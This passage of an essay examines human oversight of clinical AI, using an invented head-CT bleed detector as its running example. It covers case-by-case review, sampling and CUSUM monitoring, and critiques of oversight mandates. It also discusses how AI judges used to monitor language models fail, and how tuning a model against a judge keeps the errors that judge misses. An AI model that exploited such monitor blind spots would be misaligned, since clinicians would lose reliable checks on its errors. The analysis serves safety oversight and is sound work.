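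**Patients are owed a person who can give reasons and whom they can challenge.** A Ghent physician explained that a colleague can defend a suggestion and respond to objections, whereas with the AI "it ends with a suggestion". That complaint is out of date now that language models can discuss their recommendations at length, but a model's explanation doesn't commit any person to standing by it. A radiologist who tells a family why a bright area on a scan is blood and not calcium can show them the image, hear their doubts and change the report. To do this, the radiologist doesn't need to know how the software works but does need to have looked at the scan.

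**A clinician can stop an error before it does harm.** Suppose the tool flags a harmless calcium deposit in a patient who takes blood thinners because of an artificial heart valve. If the emergency team reverses the drug, the patient could develop a clot. A radiologist who checks the scan first can prevent this, but an audit a month later can only record it. This is the most practical of the four arguments and the easiest to test, because it holds only if clinicians notice the errors. Clinicians would also have to judge the scans the tool did not flag.

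### Tracking and tracing

Defenders of case-by-case review often call for "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define it by two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system, including the people who operate it as well as the software, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. It must respond to the right features of the world and keep doing so when circumstances change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

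A CT tool could go wrong in the same way if many of the training scans with bleeding came from trauma patients whose heads were strapped into a support, and the tool learned to recognise the support. Its accuracy in a trauma centre might look excellent, but it would fail to flag an elderly woman who walked into the hospital with a slow bleed after a fall at home.

The tool must also serve the purpose people use it for, but its flags do not separate urgent bleeds from minor ones. A radiologist can make that distinction, for example by seeing that the first flagged scan shows a small, old bleed and moving on to the next. The radiologist and the tool together can therefore meet the tracking condition even where the tool alone does not.

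Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

A hospital can fail this test even if everybody means well. Suppose the provider's engineers know that the tool misses more bleeds on thick CT slices, but think the diagnosis is the radiologist's job. The radiologist accepts responsibility for the diagnosis but doesn't know about this weakness, so no single person has both the knowledge and the responsibility. Training the radiologist would fix this.

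Neither condition requires a person to judge each output. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people can be in control without acting close to the event in space or time. A head of radiology who had tested the tool, understood its limits and accepted the blame for its mistakes could satisfy the tracing condition for the reordered queue, even though nobody approves each change.

Case-by-case review therefore needs a further argument, which Omeljančiuk and colleagues offer. They distinguish whether a system is safe to operate, which people can settle in advance, from whether its use is appropriate for a particular patient, which a clinician can answer only during the encounter. Other writers have often omitted this argument. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed 42 texts and found no robust concept of meaningful human control in health.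 The texts most often named clinicians as the people in control, but 28 of the 42 devoted only one or two paragraphs to the concept.

### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions that must all hold for a human overseer to be effective at reducing the risks from an AI system.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the person influence. For example, suppose the CT tool sends its alerts straight to the emergency team's phones. The radiologist can click "reject", but the team doesn't see the log where the click is recorded and has already started treatment.

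Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it. A radiologist lacks it if the hospital's software shows the AI's flag and today's images but cannot open the earlier scan from another hospital that shows the same calcium deposit.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose any available action and carry it out. A radiologist in the twentieth hour of a shift may have the right images and full authority but be too exhausted to concentrate on the images. Boredom can have the same effect.

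Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, which here means wanting to reduce risk while giving due weight to other interests. A hospital can accidentally undermine them. If it ranks radiologists by reports per hour and requires a written justification for each rejected flag, a radiologist who doubts a flag has two reasons to accept it anyway.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. This matters for the argument about accountability because a hospital cannot make someone responsible just by putting their name on the rota. Responsibility also feels different to people without real options. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. Other people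 may still blame overseers who had no meaningful choice.

### The cost in time

If a large hospital takes 200 head scans a day and one radiologist spends two minutes independently reviewing each one, the reviews take 6 hours and 40 minutes, leaving 80 minutes of an eight-hour shift for everything else.

The hospital could save most of this time by reviewing only the flags. At the invented tool's rates, 200 scans would produce 36 flags, which would take 72 minutes to review. The other 164 scans would take 5 hours and 28 minutes, but on average two of them contain a bleed that the tool missed. If clinicians reviewed only the flags, they would not check those two scans.

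Radiologists already read every head scan, partly because they also look for fractures, tumours and strokes, so the 6 hours and 40 minutes is not really extra work. Case-by-case review just means that the hospital can't use the tool to save that time. Review is much harder to sustain where the AI produces outputs that no clinician used to produce. If software calculated an hourly risk score for each of 500 inpatients, it would issue 12,000 scores a day, and spending even ten seconds on each would take more than 33 hours.

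In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 exam answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The study did not involve medicine, but a radiologist with 50 minutes to review 200 scans would have a similar amount of time for each.

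At that speed, most of the arguments for having a clinician judge every recommendation no longer hold. The radiologist has no time to consider the patient's history, has no independent reasons to give the family, and is less likely to stop an error. Their signature still shows whom to blame, but by the standard of Sterz and colleagues they may no longer be responsible, because they don't know enough about the case.

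Defenders can reply that this is an objection to understaffed hospitals. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that even the most virtuous clinician cannot practise well if the institution doesn't allow it. This reply is consistent, but it commits defenders to opposing even an accurate tool if the hospital won't give clinicians time to judge its recommendations. Gitau gives them another reason to insist on that time. Pathologists who hand routine work to AI may gradually lose the ability to spot its errors, so reading cases independently also maintains their skill.

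The alternative is to review fewer cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. Gitau favours systems that decline to classify ambiguous cases and send them to an expert. Both methods direct scarce attention to difficult cases, but neither would help with a bleed that the tool missed with high confidence.

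### Systems that act before anyone looks

Agentic systems plan and carry out several steps by themselves, often using other software. Such a system might find the bleed, look up the patient's medication, book a follow-up scan, request a bed in neurosurgery and draft the report. The radiologist would then see five linked actions, some of which had already taken effect. If each step were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all five would be right only 77% of the time.

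Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, describe the change as one of causal distance, because fewer events separate a system's output from what happens to the patient when the system acts instead of supplying information. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany about this prospect. They expected less routine administration but more monitoring, checking and handling of exceptions. Mache and colleagues summarised one theme as "delegating action without delegating responsibility".

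One way to defend case-by-case review is to require it only at the steps that matter most. WHO's guidance already recommends that professionals, patients and designers together choose points for human supervision before and after the algorithm, and that machine autonomy be reversible. Under this approach, the CT agent could collect records and draft a report on its own, but it could not order a drug or a transfer until a radiologist had confirmed the bleed.

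This works only if the reviewer also checks the earlier steps. If the agent opened the wrong patient's medication list, its drug order might still look reasonable. Tambone and colleagues argue that overseers need the competence and independence to form their own judgement, and that a human presence alone is not enough. Forming that judgement takes time, and the more of the work an agent prepares, the more the reviewer has to reconstruct.

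Another defence relies on checks made in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss aircraft systems that steer away from a collision in a split second. Pilots normally defer to these systems, but have a duty to make sure beforehand that the equipment will let them do what they ought to do. A hospital could treat an agent that books follow-up scans in the same way, which would fit the World Medical Association's allowance for well-defined tasks. People would still control the agent and be answerable for it, but no clinician would judge each booking before it took effect.

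## The case for checking the system at regular intervals, and how it is done

If a hospital lets software reorder a queue or book a follow-up scan without a clinician's approval, it needs some other way to find out whether the software still works. Supporters of periodic checks think the hospital needs this even where a clinician judges every output, because one person looking at one case cannot see a pattern. Suppose the CT tool starts to miss bleeds in patients who have recently had brain surgery. Twelve radiologists share the work, and each comes across one such miss in a given month. Each corrects the report and reasonably puts the mistake down to a difficult scan. Only someone who sees all twelve cases together will notice that every patient had recently had brain surgery.

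The cautious version of this position adds periodic checks to case-by-case review. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Medicine*, Saboury, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), writing for the AI task force of a US professional society, wanted both people in the loop and independent professional bodies to monitor high-risk systems after sale, much as such bodies certify and recertify doctors. A bolder version would move most of the human effort from checking individual outputs to checking the system as a whole.

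Current practice satisfies neither version. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

### Who looks at what, and how often

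The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which came out of a 2025 research seminar in Germany, includes a worked plan for AI on head CT scans. In each of its three layers, people follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. The layers differ in what people can see and what they can change.

| Layer | Who | What they look at | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
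| Real-time | Reporting radiologists | One output, the images, the patient's earlier scans | Continuously, during clinical work | Ignore or override the output, get a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Flag rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times | Weekly or monthly, and after an incident, a sudden shift or an update | Retrain, restrict or suspend the tool, change local protocols |
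| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse events, signs of use outside the approved purpose | At scheduled audits and after serious incidents | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

The layers depend on each other for information. A radiologist who dismisses a false flag has protected one patient, but the senior radiologist learns nothing from it unless the software logs the dismissal. Gaube and colleagues also list ways the systemic layer can fail. Staff may get so used to a fault that they stop reporting it, or each may assume that a colleague is dealing with it. Averages can hide clinically important errors. When the researchers applied the framework to a hiring system, they found that two formally appointed overseers could easily leave the work to each other.

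They tried the framework on paper for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and diagnosis. This shows that people can fill it in and learn from it, but nobody yet knows whether hospitals that use it harm fewer patients. It also leaves open the partly statistical questions of how many scans the senior radiologist should re-read each month and how bad the results must be before she acts.

### Writing down what normal looks like

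A checking programme starts with a written statement of what the tool should do, for which patients, and how far its results may deviate before someone investigates. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published non-binding practical guides to the AI Act on 16 December 2025, after a trial scheme with twelve high-risk systems from Spanish companies. Under AESIA's *Post-market monitoring guideline*, an indicator must have an acceptable range and a known consequence for leaving that range. For every monitoring task, the provider should document the purpose, the frequency, the person responsible and how to record the result.

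The share of scans that the CT tool flags is an easy indicator to track, because nobody has to read anything to calculate it. In the invented example from the first section, the share was 18%. A hospital with 200 head scans a day would have 1,400 a week, and if nothing changed, the weekly share would almost always fall between 15% and 21%, with only chance variation. A week at 26% would mean that something had changed in the patients, the scanners or the software. The indicator is crude, however, because opposite errors can cancel out. If the tool began to miss ten more bleeds and raise ten more false flags in every 1,000 scans, the share would still be 18%.

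The choice of range matters as much as the choice of indicator. AESIA's illustrative range for recall (sensitivity) is 80% to 100%. If a hospital copied it, the invented tool's sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% without leaving the range. AESIA says providers should choose indicators based on a risk assessment of their own system, so it does not intend anyone to copy the examples, but a provider in a hurry might still copy them.

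AESIA distinguishes continuous monitoring, in which software sends an alert when an indicator leaves its range, from periodic monitoring, in which people make regular manual assessments. Error rates often need periodic monitoring, because nobody knows whether a flag is right when the tool raises it. AESIA also recommends that the alert system send regular messages when all is well. Without them, a supervisor who has heard nothing for a month cannot tell whether the tool is working properly or the alert system has failed.

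### Fixed cases and fresh cases

The hospital then needs two collections of scans, one that stays the same and one that keeps changing.

The fixed collection might hold 300 scans on which an expert panel has agreed, 150 of them with bleeding. It should include thick and thin slices, calcium deposits, recent surgery and examples of every kind of bleed that the tool has missed before. Staff rerun the tool on these scans after each software update. Since the scans are identical, any difference in the results comes from the software. Staff should compare individual scans as well as the total, because a small change in the total can result from larger gains and losses. If the old version found 135 of the 150 bleeds and the new one finds 132, the new version may have found six that the old one missed and missed nine that the old one found. If all nine are thin films of blood in elderly patients,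 the update has made the tool worse for those patients.

The fixed collection does not test the tool on the kinds of patients who have started to arrive since the panel assembled it. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, therefore recommend pairing fixed reference cases with clinicians' review of fresh ones. Their subject is AI that grades text written by other AI, but the reasoning also applies to scans. They also warn that a sealed set of test cases stops being an independent test once its results guide revisions. Sending the provider the nine lost scans helps it repair the tool, but the hospital should then replace those scans, because the next version may improve on them without improving on similar ones.

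Rerunning the tool after each update requires knowing when it has been updated. This is difficult when the provider has built its product on a model licensed from another company. The FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes to such a model, for example through contracts or technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If a tool always gives the same answer to the same scan, one simple control would be to run the same twenty scans through it every night. A different answer would mean that the software, or the way images reach it, had changed.

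### How many fresh scans to read

For the changing collection, the hospital draws a random sample of recent outputs and has people judge them. Suppose the tool is wrong on a proportion *p* of scans. The chance that one randomly chosen output is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* outputs in a sample are right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So the chance of seeing at least one error is

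1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system has an error rate of 2%, reviewers need to check 149 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If they check that many and find none, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2%, but they have no grounds for thinking that it is zero.

Missed bleeds are rarer than errors in general, so reviewers have to read more scans to find one. If 5% of a hospital's head scans show bleeding and the tool misses one bleed in ten, 0.5% of all scans contain a miss. Reviewers would have to read 598 random scans for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At two minutes a scan, that would take about 20 hours, and the sample would contain three misses on average, far too few to tell whether the tool is getting worse.

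Stratified sampling reduces the number of scans the hospital has to review. The hospital divides the scans into groups, or strata, and decides how many to draw from each. If it can list patients with a confirmed bleed, from discharge diagnoses or later scans, it can check the tool's results for those patients alone. The tool can be expected to miss one in ten of these bleeds, so 29 scans are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, and 100 scans would give an estimate of sensitivity that is accurate to within about six percentage points. However, if the tool and the radiologist both overlooked a bleed and the patient went home, that scan probably isn't on the list.

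Reviewers therefore still have to read some scans that nobody thinks show blood, and stratifying helps here too. Out of 10,000 scans with the rates above, the tool would leave 8,600 unflagged, and 50 of those would contain a missed bleed. Suppose that 1,000 of the unflagged scans scored just below the threshold for a flag, and that these include 30 of the 50 misses. Reviewers would need to read 99 scans from that group for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. The other 7,600 scans contain 20 misses, and reviewers would need to read 1,137 of them for the same chance. Bleeds that the tool scored well below the threshold are therefore hard to find with any sampling scheme.

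Reviewers need to weight the results from different strata differently. Suppose they read 100 of the near-threshold scans and find three misses, then read 300 of the others and find one. If they pooled the four misses in 400 scans, they would estimate 86 misses among the 8,600. Scaling up each stratum separately gives 30 and about 25, or 55 in total, which is much closer to the true 50. Abou Mrad and colleagues similarly advise analysing targeted high-risk samples separately and using a random review of unflagged cases to estimate how many problems the system has missed.

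### Reading without the tool's answer

The reviewers should not see what the tool proposed, or automation bias could affect the check too. Abou Mrad and colleagues want auditors blinded for this reason, and cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. For the CT tool, the signed report must be hidden too, because its author had seen the flag. For decisions that are hard to score, AESIA suggests that the organisation keep a control sample that people handle entirely by the old procedure, and compare their decisions with the system's.

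Two reviewers read each scan independently, and a third settles any disagreement by a method the hospital fixed in advance. The hospital should keep the original readings after the third reviewer decides, because they show how hard the question was. Experts can disagree a great deal. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The AI's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's answers were treated as correct.

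They recommend treating questions with a correct answer differently from questions on which experts can reasonably differ. Whether a scan shows blood usually has a correct answer, so a disagreement means somebody has made a mistake. Whether a small bleed should have gone to the top of the worklist is a matter of judgement, so it may be useful to check whether the tool's ranking falls outside the range of the radiologists' opinions.

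The hospital should also re-read some scans on which the tool and the reviewer agreed, because both may have made the same error. For example, a neural network and a tired radiologist can both mistake a thin bleed for normal bone.

### Figures that hide the problem

A single figure, such as the percentage of outputs that were right, can badly mislead reviewers. Abou Mrad and colleagues show this with a constructed example in which an AI grader and a group of clinicians disagree on 10 of 100 medical notes. The grader misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, it has caught 45 of them, a sensitivity of 90%, but if only five are unsafe, it has caught none. Agreement is 90% in both cases. Likewise, a CT tool that never flagged anything would be right on 95% of scans in a hospital where 5% show bleeding.

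Reviewers need to calculate separate error rates for subgroups of patients, but the samples quickly become small. Suppose that reviewers check 200 outputs a month and the tool is normally wrong on 4% of them. If a tenth of the patients have had brain surgery, the sample includes about 20 of their scans. An error rate of 12% in that group would produce two or three errors a month. But even at the ordinary 4%, about one month in five would have two or more errors. After a year the difference is clear, with about 29 errors in 240 scans instead of 10. A hospital that doesn't want to wait a year has to check more scans from the groups it is worried about.

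People can also watch for drift in the scans that go into the tool. Dolin and colleagues argue that a change in the data and a loss of performance are separate questions that need separate statistical tests. A hospital might replace all its scanners and find that the tool works just as well on the new images. A tool may also get worse at finding a particular kind of bleed while the average brightness, slice thickness and patient age stay the same. A hospital that tested only the inputs would raise a needless alarm in the first case and miss the problem in the second.

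Override rates are harder to interpret. In separate guidance on human oversight, AESIA (2025) recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the action the responsible person finally took. With the invented tool, radiologists should reject about 90 of the 180 flags. If they rejected only 54, more of the patients may have had bleeds, the tool may have improved, or the radiologists may have accepted 36 false flags. Only a blind re-reading of the accepted flags can show which explanation is correct.

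AESIA also suggests testing the readers with a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds into the system to deliberately produce some wrong outputs. The hospital uses it in training and before launch to see who notices them. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, since a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. That restriction is sensible, but it limits what the test can show, because radiologists in a training session expect to be tested and may be more alert than they would be on a night shift.

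### Telling a lasting change from bad luck

AESIA advises providers to keep a history of test results. In its example, a system scores 99.8%, then 99.6%, then 99.2%, all well above the minimum of 98%. No single result is a cause for concern, but the series seems to show a decline. The advice is good, but a history alone isn't enough. If each test had 500 cases, those scores would correspond to one, two and four errors, a difference that luck could easily produce.

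A control chart is a standard way of separating luck from change. Take the tool that errs on 4% of outputs, with 200 checks a month. Reviewers expect eight errors, but they will find five in some months and eleven in others. The chart plots each month's error rate against a limit that chance alone will rarely cross, usually three standard errors above the baseline:

0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.082

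The upper limit is about 8.2%, so it takes 17 errors in one month to trigger an alarm. If the tool hasn't changed, that will happen about once in 27 years.

The chart gives few false alarms, but it is slow to detect a real rise in errors. If the error rate rises to 6%, the reviewers will find 12 errors in an average month, and they will find the 17 or more needed to trigger an alarm in only about one month in ten. The chart will more likely than not give no alarm in the first six months. Checking 800 outputs a month would lower the alarm limit to about 6.1%, and a rise to 6% would then trigger an alarm in nearly half of all months. But reading 800 scans at two minutes each takes almost 27 hours.

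A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, makes fuller use of the same 200 checks by carrying evidence over from month to month. Reviewers set a reference value of ten, halfway between the eight errors they normally expect and the twelve they would expect at a 6% error rate. Each month they subtract ten from the number of errors and add the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative. The total stays near zero while the tool works normally, because each month takes away two on average, but after a lasting rise to 6% each month adds two on average. The example below uses invented counts, and the alarm goes off when the total reaches ten.

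| Month | Errors in 200 checks | Control chart (alarm at 17) | Running total (alarm at 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | No alarm | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | No alarm | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | No alarm | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | No alarm | 7 |
| 5 | 12 | No alarm | 9 |
| 6 | 13 | No alarm | 12 (alarm) |

With these settings, false alarms are roughly as rare as on the control chart, but a rise to 6% sets off the alarm after five or six months on average instead of ten or eleven. Cumulative sums are good at detecting small, gradual changes, which is also the reason *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting when medical AI gets worse, gives for using them. A control chart reacts better to a single terrible month. If the tool made 17 errors in a month after a long good spell, the chart would give an alarm, but the running total would be seven, too low for an alarm. A department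 may as well keep both.

Medicine has used these methods on doctors for some time. Abou Mrad and colleagues point to risk-adjusted cumulative sums, which statisticians developed to monitor surgeons. Risk adjustment compares a surgeon's results with those expected for the same patients, so that treating the sickest patients does not in itself set off an alarm. For a CT tool, it would prevent a false alarm in a month with unusually many faint bleeds. Researchers have run a related test retrospectively on deaths at the Bristol children's heart surgery unit and among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them.

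Even the faster method allows many errors through before anyone acts. At 200 scans a day, or about 6,000 a month, a rise in the error rate from 4% to 6% means 120 additional errors a month. By the time the cumulative sum triggers an alarm, there will have been well over 600 additional errors. Most would probably be false flags, which waste time but do less damage than missed bleeds, and a radiologist who reads every scan would catch many of the rest. This is a strong reason to prefer the cautious version of the position, in which periodic checks accompany case-by-case review. A hospital that relied on periodic checks alone would need either a very large sample or a task in which several hundred extra errors do little harm.

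### Deciding in advance what to do about an alarm

The hospital should write down beforehand what each result will lead to and who has the authority to decide, because an alarm is of little use if the department then spends three months arguing about what it means. The people who chose the tool may be inclined to wait for one more month of data, and they will always have a plausible reason to. The plan below is invented, but the roles follow the examples given by Gaube and colleagues.

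| What happens | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The weekly share of flagged scans leaves its range | Check the scanners, the software version and the mix of patients | Clinical safety officer |
| The cumulative sum reaches its threshold, or an old fault returns | Investigate, and read extra scans | Senior radiologist |
| Misses cluster in one group of patients | Stop using the tool for that group | Radiology governance committee |
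| A patient comes to serious harm after a miss | Suspend the tool for the affected use and inform the provider | Clinical lead |

For AI graders, Abou Mrad and colleagues would likewise start a review when a statistical threshold is crossed, a known failure reappears or someone reports serious harm. They add that switching off a system can remove a safeguard, so the hospital should test its fallback before the system goes live. Suppose a radiology department has cut its night staff because its CT tool puts scans with likely bleeds first. If the department suspends the tool, it returns to the ordinary worklist with fewer staff, and patients with bleeds may wait longer than they did before the tool was introduced.

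The person who decides how to respond to an alarm should record the reasons, even when the decision is to do nothing. An auditor who finds four alarms in a year and no action needs to know whether someone investigated each alarm and found a harmless cause.

### Language models that change between checks

Regular checks are harder when the output is text. If the CT tool's provider added a language model to draft radiology reports, there would be no single correct report to compare each draft with, and the model might change several times a year. Clinicians can judge drafts by reading them against the images, but not as fast as models produce them. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week.

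Developers therefore use a second model, an "AI judge", to grade the first one's writing. This lets them check far more text, but judges can miss serious errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight judge designs, which detected added or altered facts well but did little better than chance at detecting missing ones. Their example is a note that leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. In an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's medicine, judges asked for a simple pass or fail passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

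The judge can also change while the model under test stays the same. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that saw such a jump during monitoring would naturally blame the note-writing system.

To tell these apart, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having the judge regularly re-grade a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled. If its grades on those notes shift, the judge has changed. Clinicians also grade a random sample of new notes without seeing the judge's grades, and a cumulative sum tracks how often they disagree with it. If disagreement rises while the judge's grades on the fixed notes hold steady, the likely cause is a change in the note-writing system or in the patients. The statistical method is the same as for the CT scans, except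 that it tracks disagreements instead of errors.

The judge becomes even less reliable as a monitor if developers also use its scores to improve the system. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one judge, but by only 13.1 points when scored by a judge from a different model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Developers who keep whichever version scores best will tend to keep the errors that the judge misses. So clinicians who had no part in building the judge need to compare the old and new versions on cases that neither team has used. Abou Mrad and colleagues present these requirements as proposals and say that their feasibility and benefits still need testing.

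### Who should do the checking

AESIA addresses its monitoring guide mainly to providers, and describes the hospital's part as reporting incidents and abnormal behaviour. Article 72 of the AI Act also focuses on providers, and it lets device manufacturers build the AI monitoring into the surveillance systems they already run under European device law. Providers understand the software and can compare many hospitals, but they rarely learn what was wrong with each patient, and they have a commercial interest in good results. The hospital has the diagnoses and the radiologists, but usually too few scans of any one kind.

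A registry, which pools results from many hospitals, can supply enough cases to estimate sensitivity for rare findings. If a rare type of bleed appears on one scan in 1,000, a hospital with 6,000 head scans a month would see six cases, too few to estimate sensitivity. Thirty such hospitals would see 180 and could estimate it to within about five percentage points. Pooling also helps locate the cause of a problem. If sensitivity falls at one hospital, the likely explanation is local, such as a new scanning protocol, but if it falls everywhere after the same update, the cause is the software. The American College of Radiology runs a registry for AI tools called Assess-AI. Participating hospitals would still need some blind readings, since pooling does not remove automation bias from signed reports.

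In September 2025, the US FDA asked for practical experience with measuring how AI devices perform in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on AI that writes text or makes images. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the ideas for monitoring after sale include periodic benchmarking (rerunning a standard set of tests), clinicians' review of a sample of outputs, and monitoring for declining performance. The FDA took as its model the way doctors are trained, licensed and periodically re-evaluated. The agency stresses on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years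 away.

The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. The arithmetic above gives some support to that reluctance, because a monthly check of 200 outputs takes about half a year to detect a rise in errors from 4% to 6%, and patients bear the risk in the meantime. The trade looks more reasonable for a tool if a clinician still reads every output.

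AESIA takes a similar view of high-risk systems. It usually recommends human-in-the-loop oversight even when there are many outputs, and advises against having people intervene only afterwards, because the harm may be hard to reverse.

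## The case that required oversight gives false assurance

AESIA's advice to keep a person in the loop protects patients only if that person can notice and correct the system's mistakes. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people mostly cannot, and that laws requiring such oversight also cause harm by making flawed tools look safe. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, so his criticism applies to case-by-case review. He does not object to periodic checks, and wants public bodies to plan them before they adopt a tool.

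### What 41 policies ask of people

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers on algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that a person must keep discretion over the decision. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, and Green counts the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines and the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act among these.

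He argues that the word "solely" lets an organisation escape the rule by having someone click "approve", though the SCHUFA judgment has since made that harder in the EU. He also argues that people use discretion badly. US judges who saw a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk often overrode its recommendation to release the person before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London trusted their facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

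Under policies that call for "meaningful" involvement, overseers should understand the system, be free to disagree with it and weigh all the other information. Green found that none of these policies defines "meaningful" and that there is little evidence these conditions help. In some studies, explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described part of the difficulty in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check the machine. This applies less to the CT tool than to a court, because a radiologist can often see the blood on a scan, whereas nobody can tell by looking at a defendant whether the police will arrest him again within two years. Green also mentions a counterexample, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many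 of their tool's errors. The next section describes experiments on clinicians, which are better evidence for hospitals.

Green's second claim is that the policies lend legitimacy to bad tools. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence before it because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the program. Green finds this circular because courts have no reason to use COMPAS if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, the court should have looked harder at whether it was any good. A hospital makes the same mistake if it assumes that the radiologist's final say makes it unnecessary to ask how many bleeds the CT tool misses.

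Green gives examples of this second claim but does not measure how often it happens. Research cited by Laux (2023) in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* gives the mechanism some support. It suggests that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop.

### A signature every 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews. Cigna had a list of the tests and procedures it would accept for each diagnosis. When a claim didn't match the list, software marked it for denial, and company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees.

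Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 10,000 hours it would have taken at two minutes a claim. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

The software, known as PXDX (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), applied a fixed list and was not a learning system. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PXDX is even an "algorithm". We can therefore learn nothing about drift from this case, and little about automation bias, because doctors who never see the file have nothing to weigh against the software's output. The case is relevant because patients could not tell from a doctor's name on a letter whether a doctor had considered their claim.

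One of those patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so an appeals process would have caught few of the mistakes.

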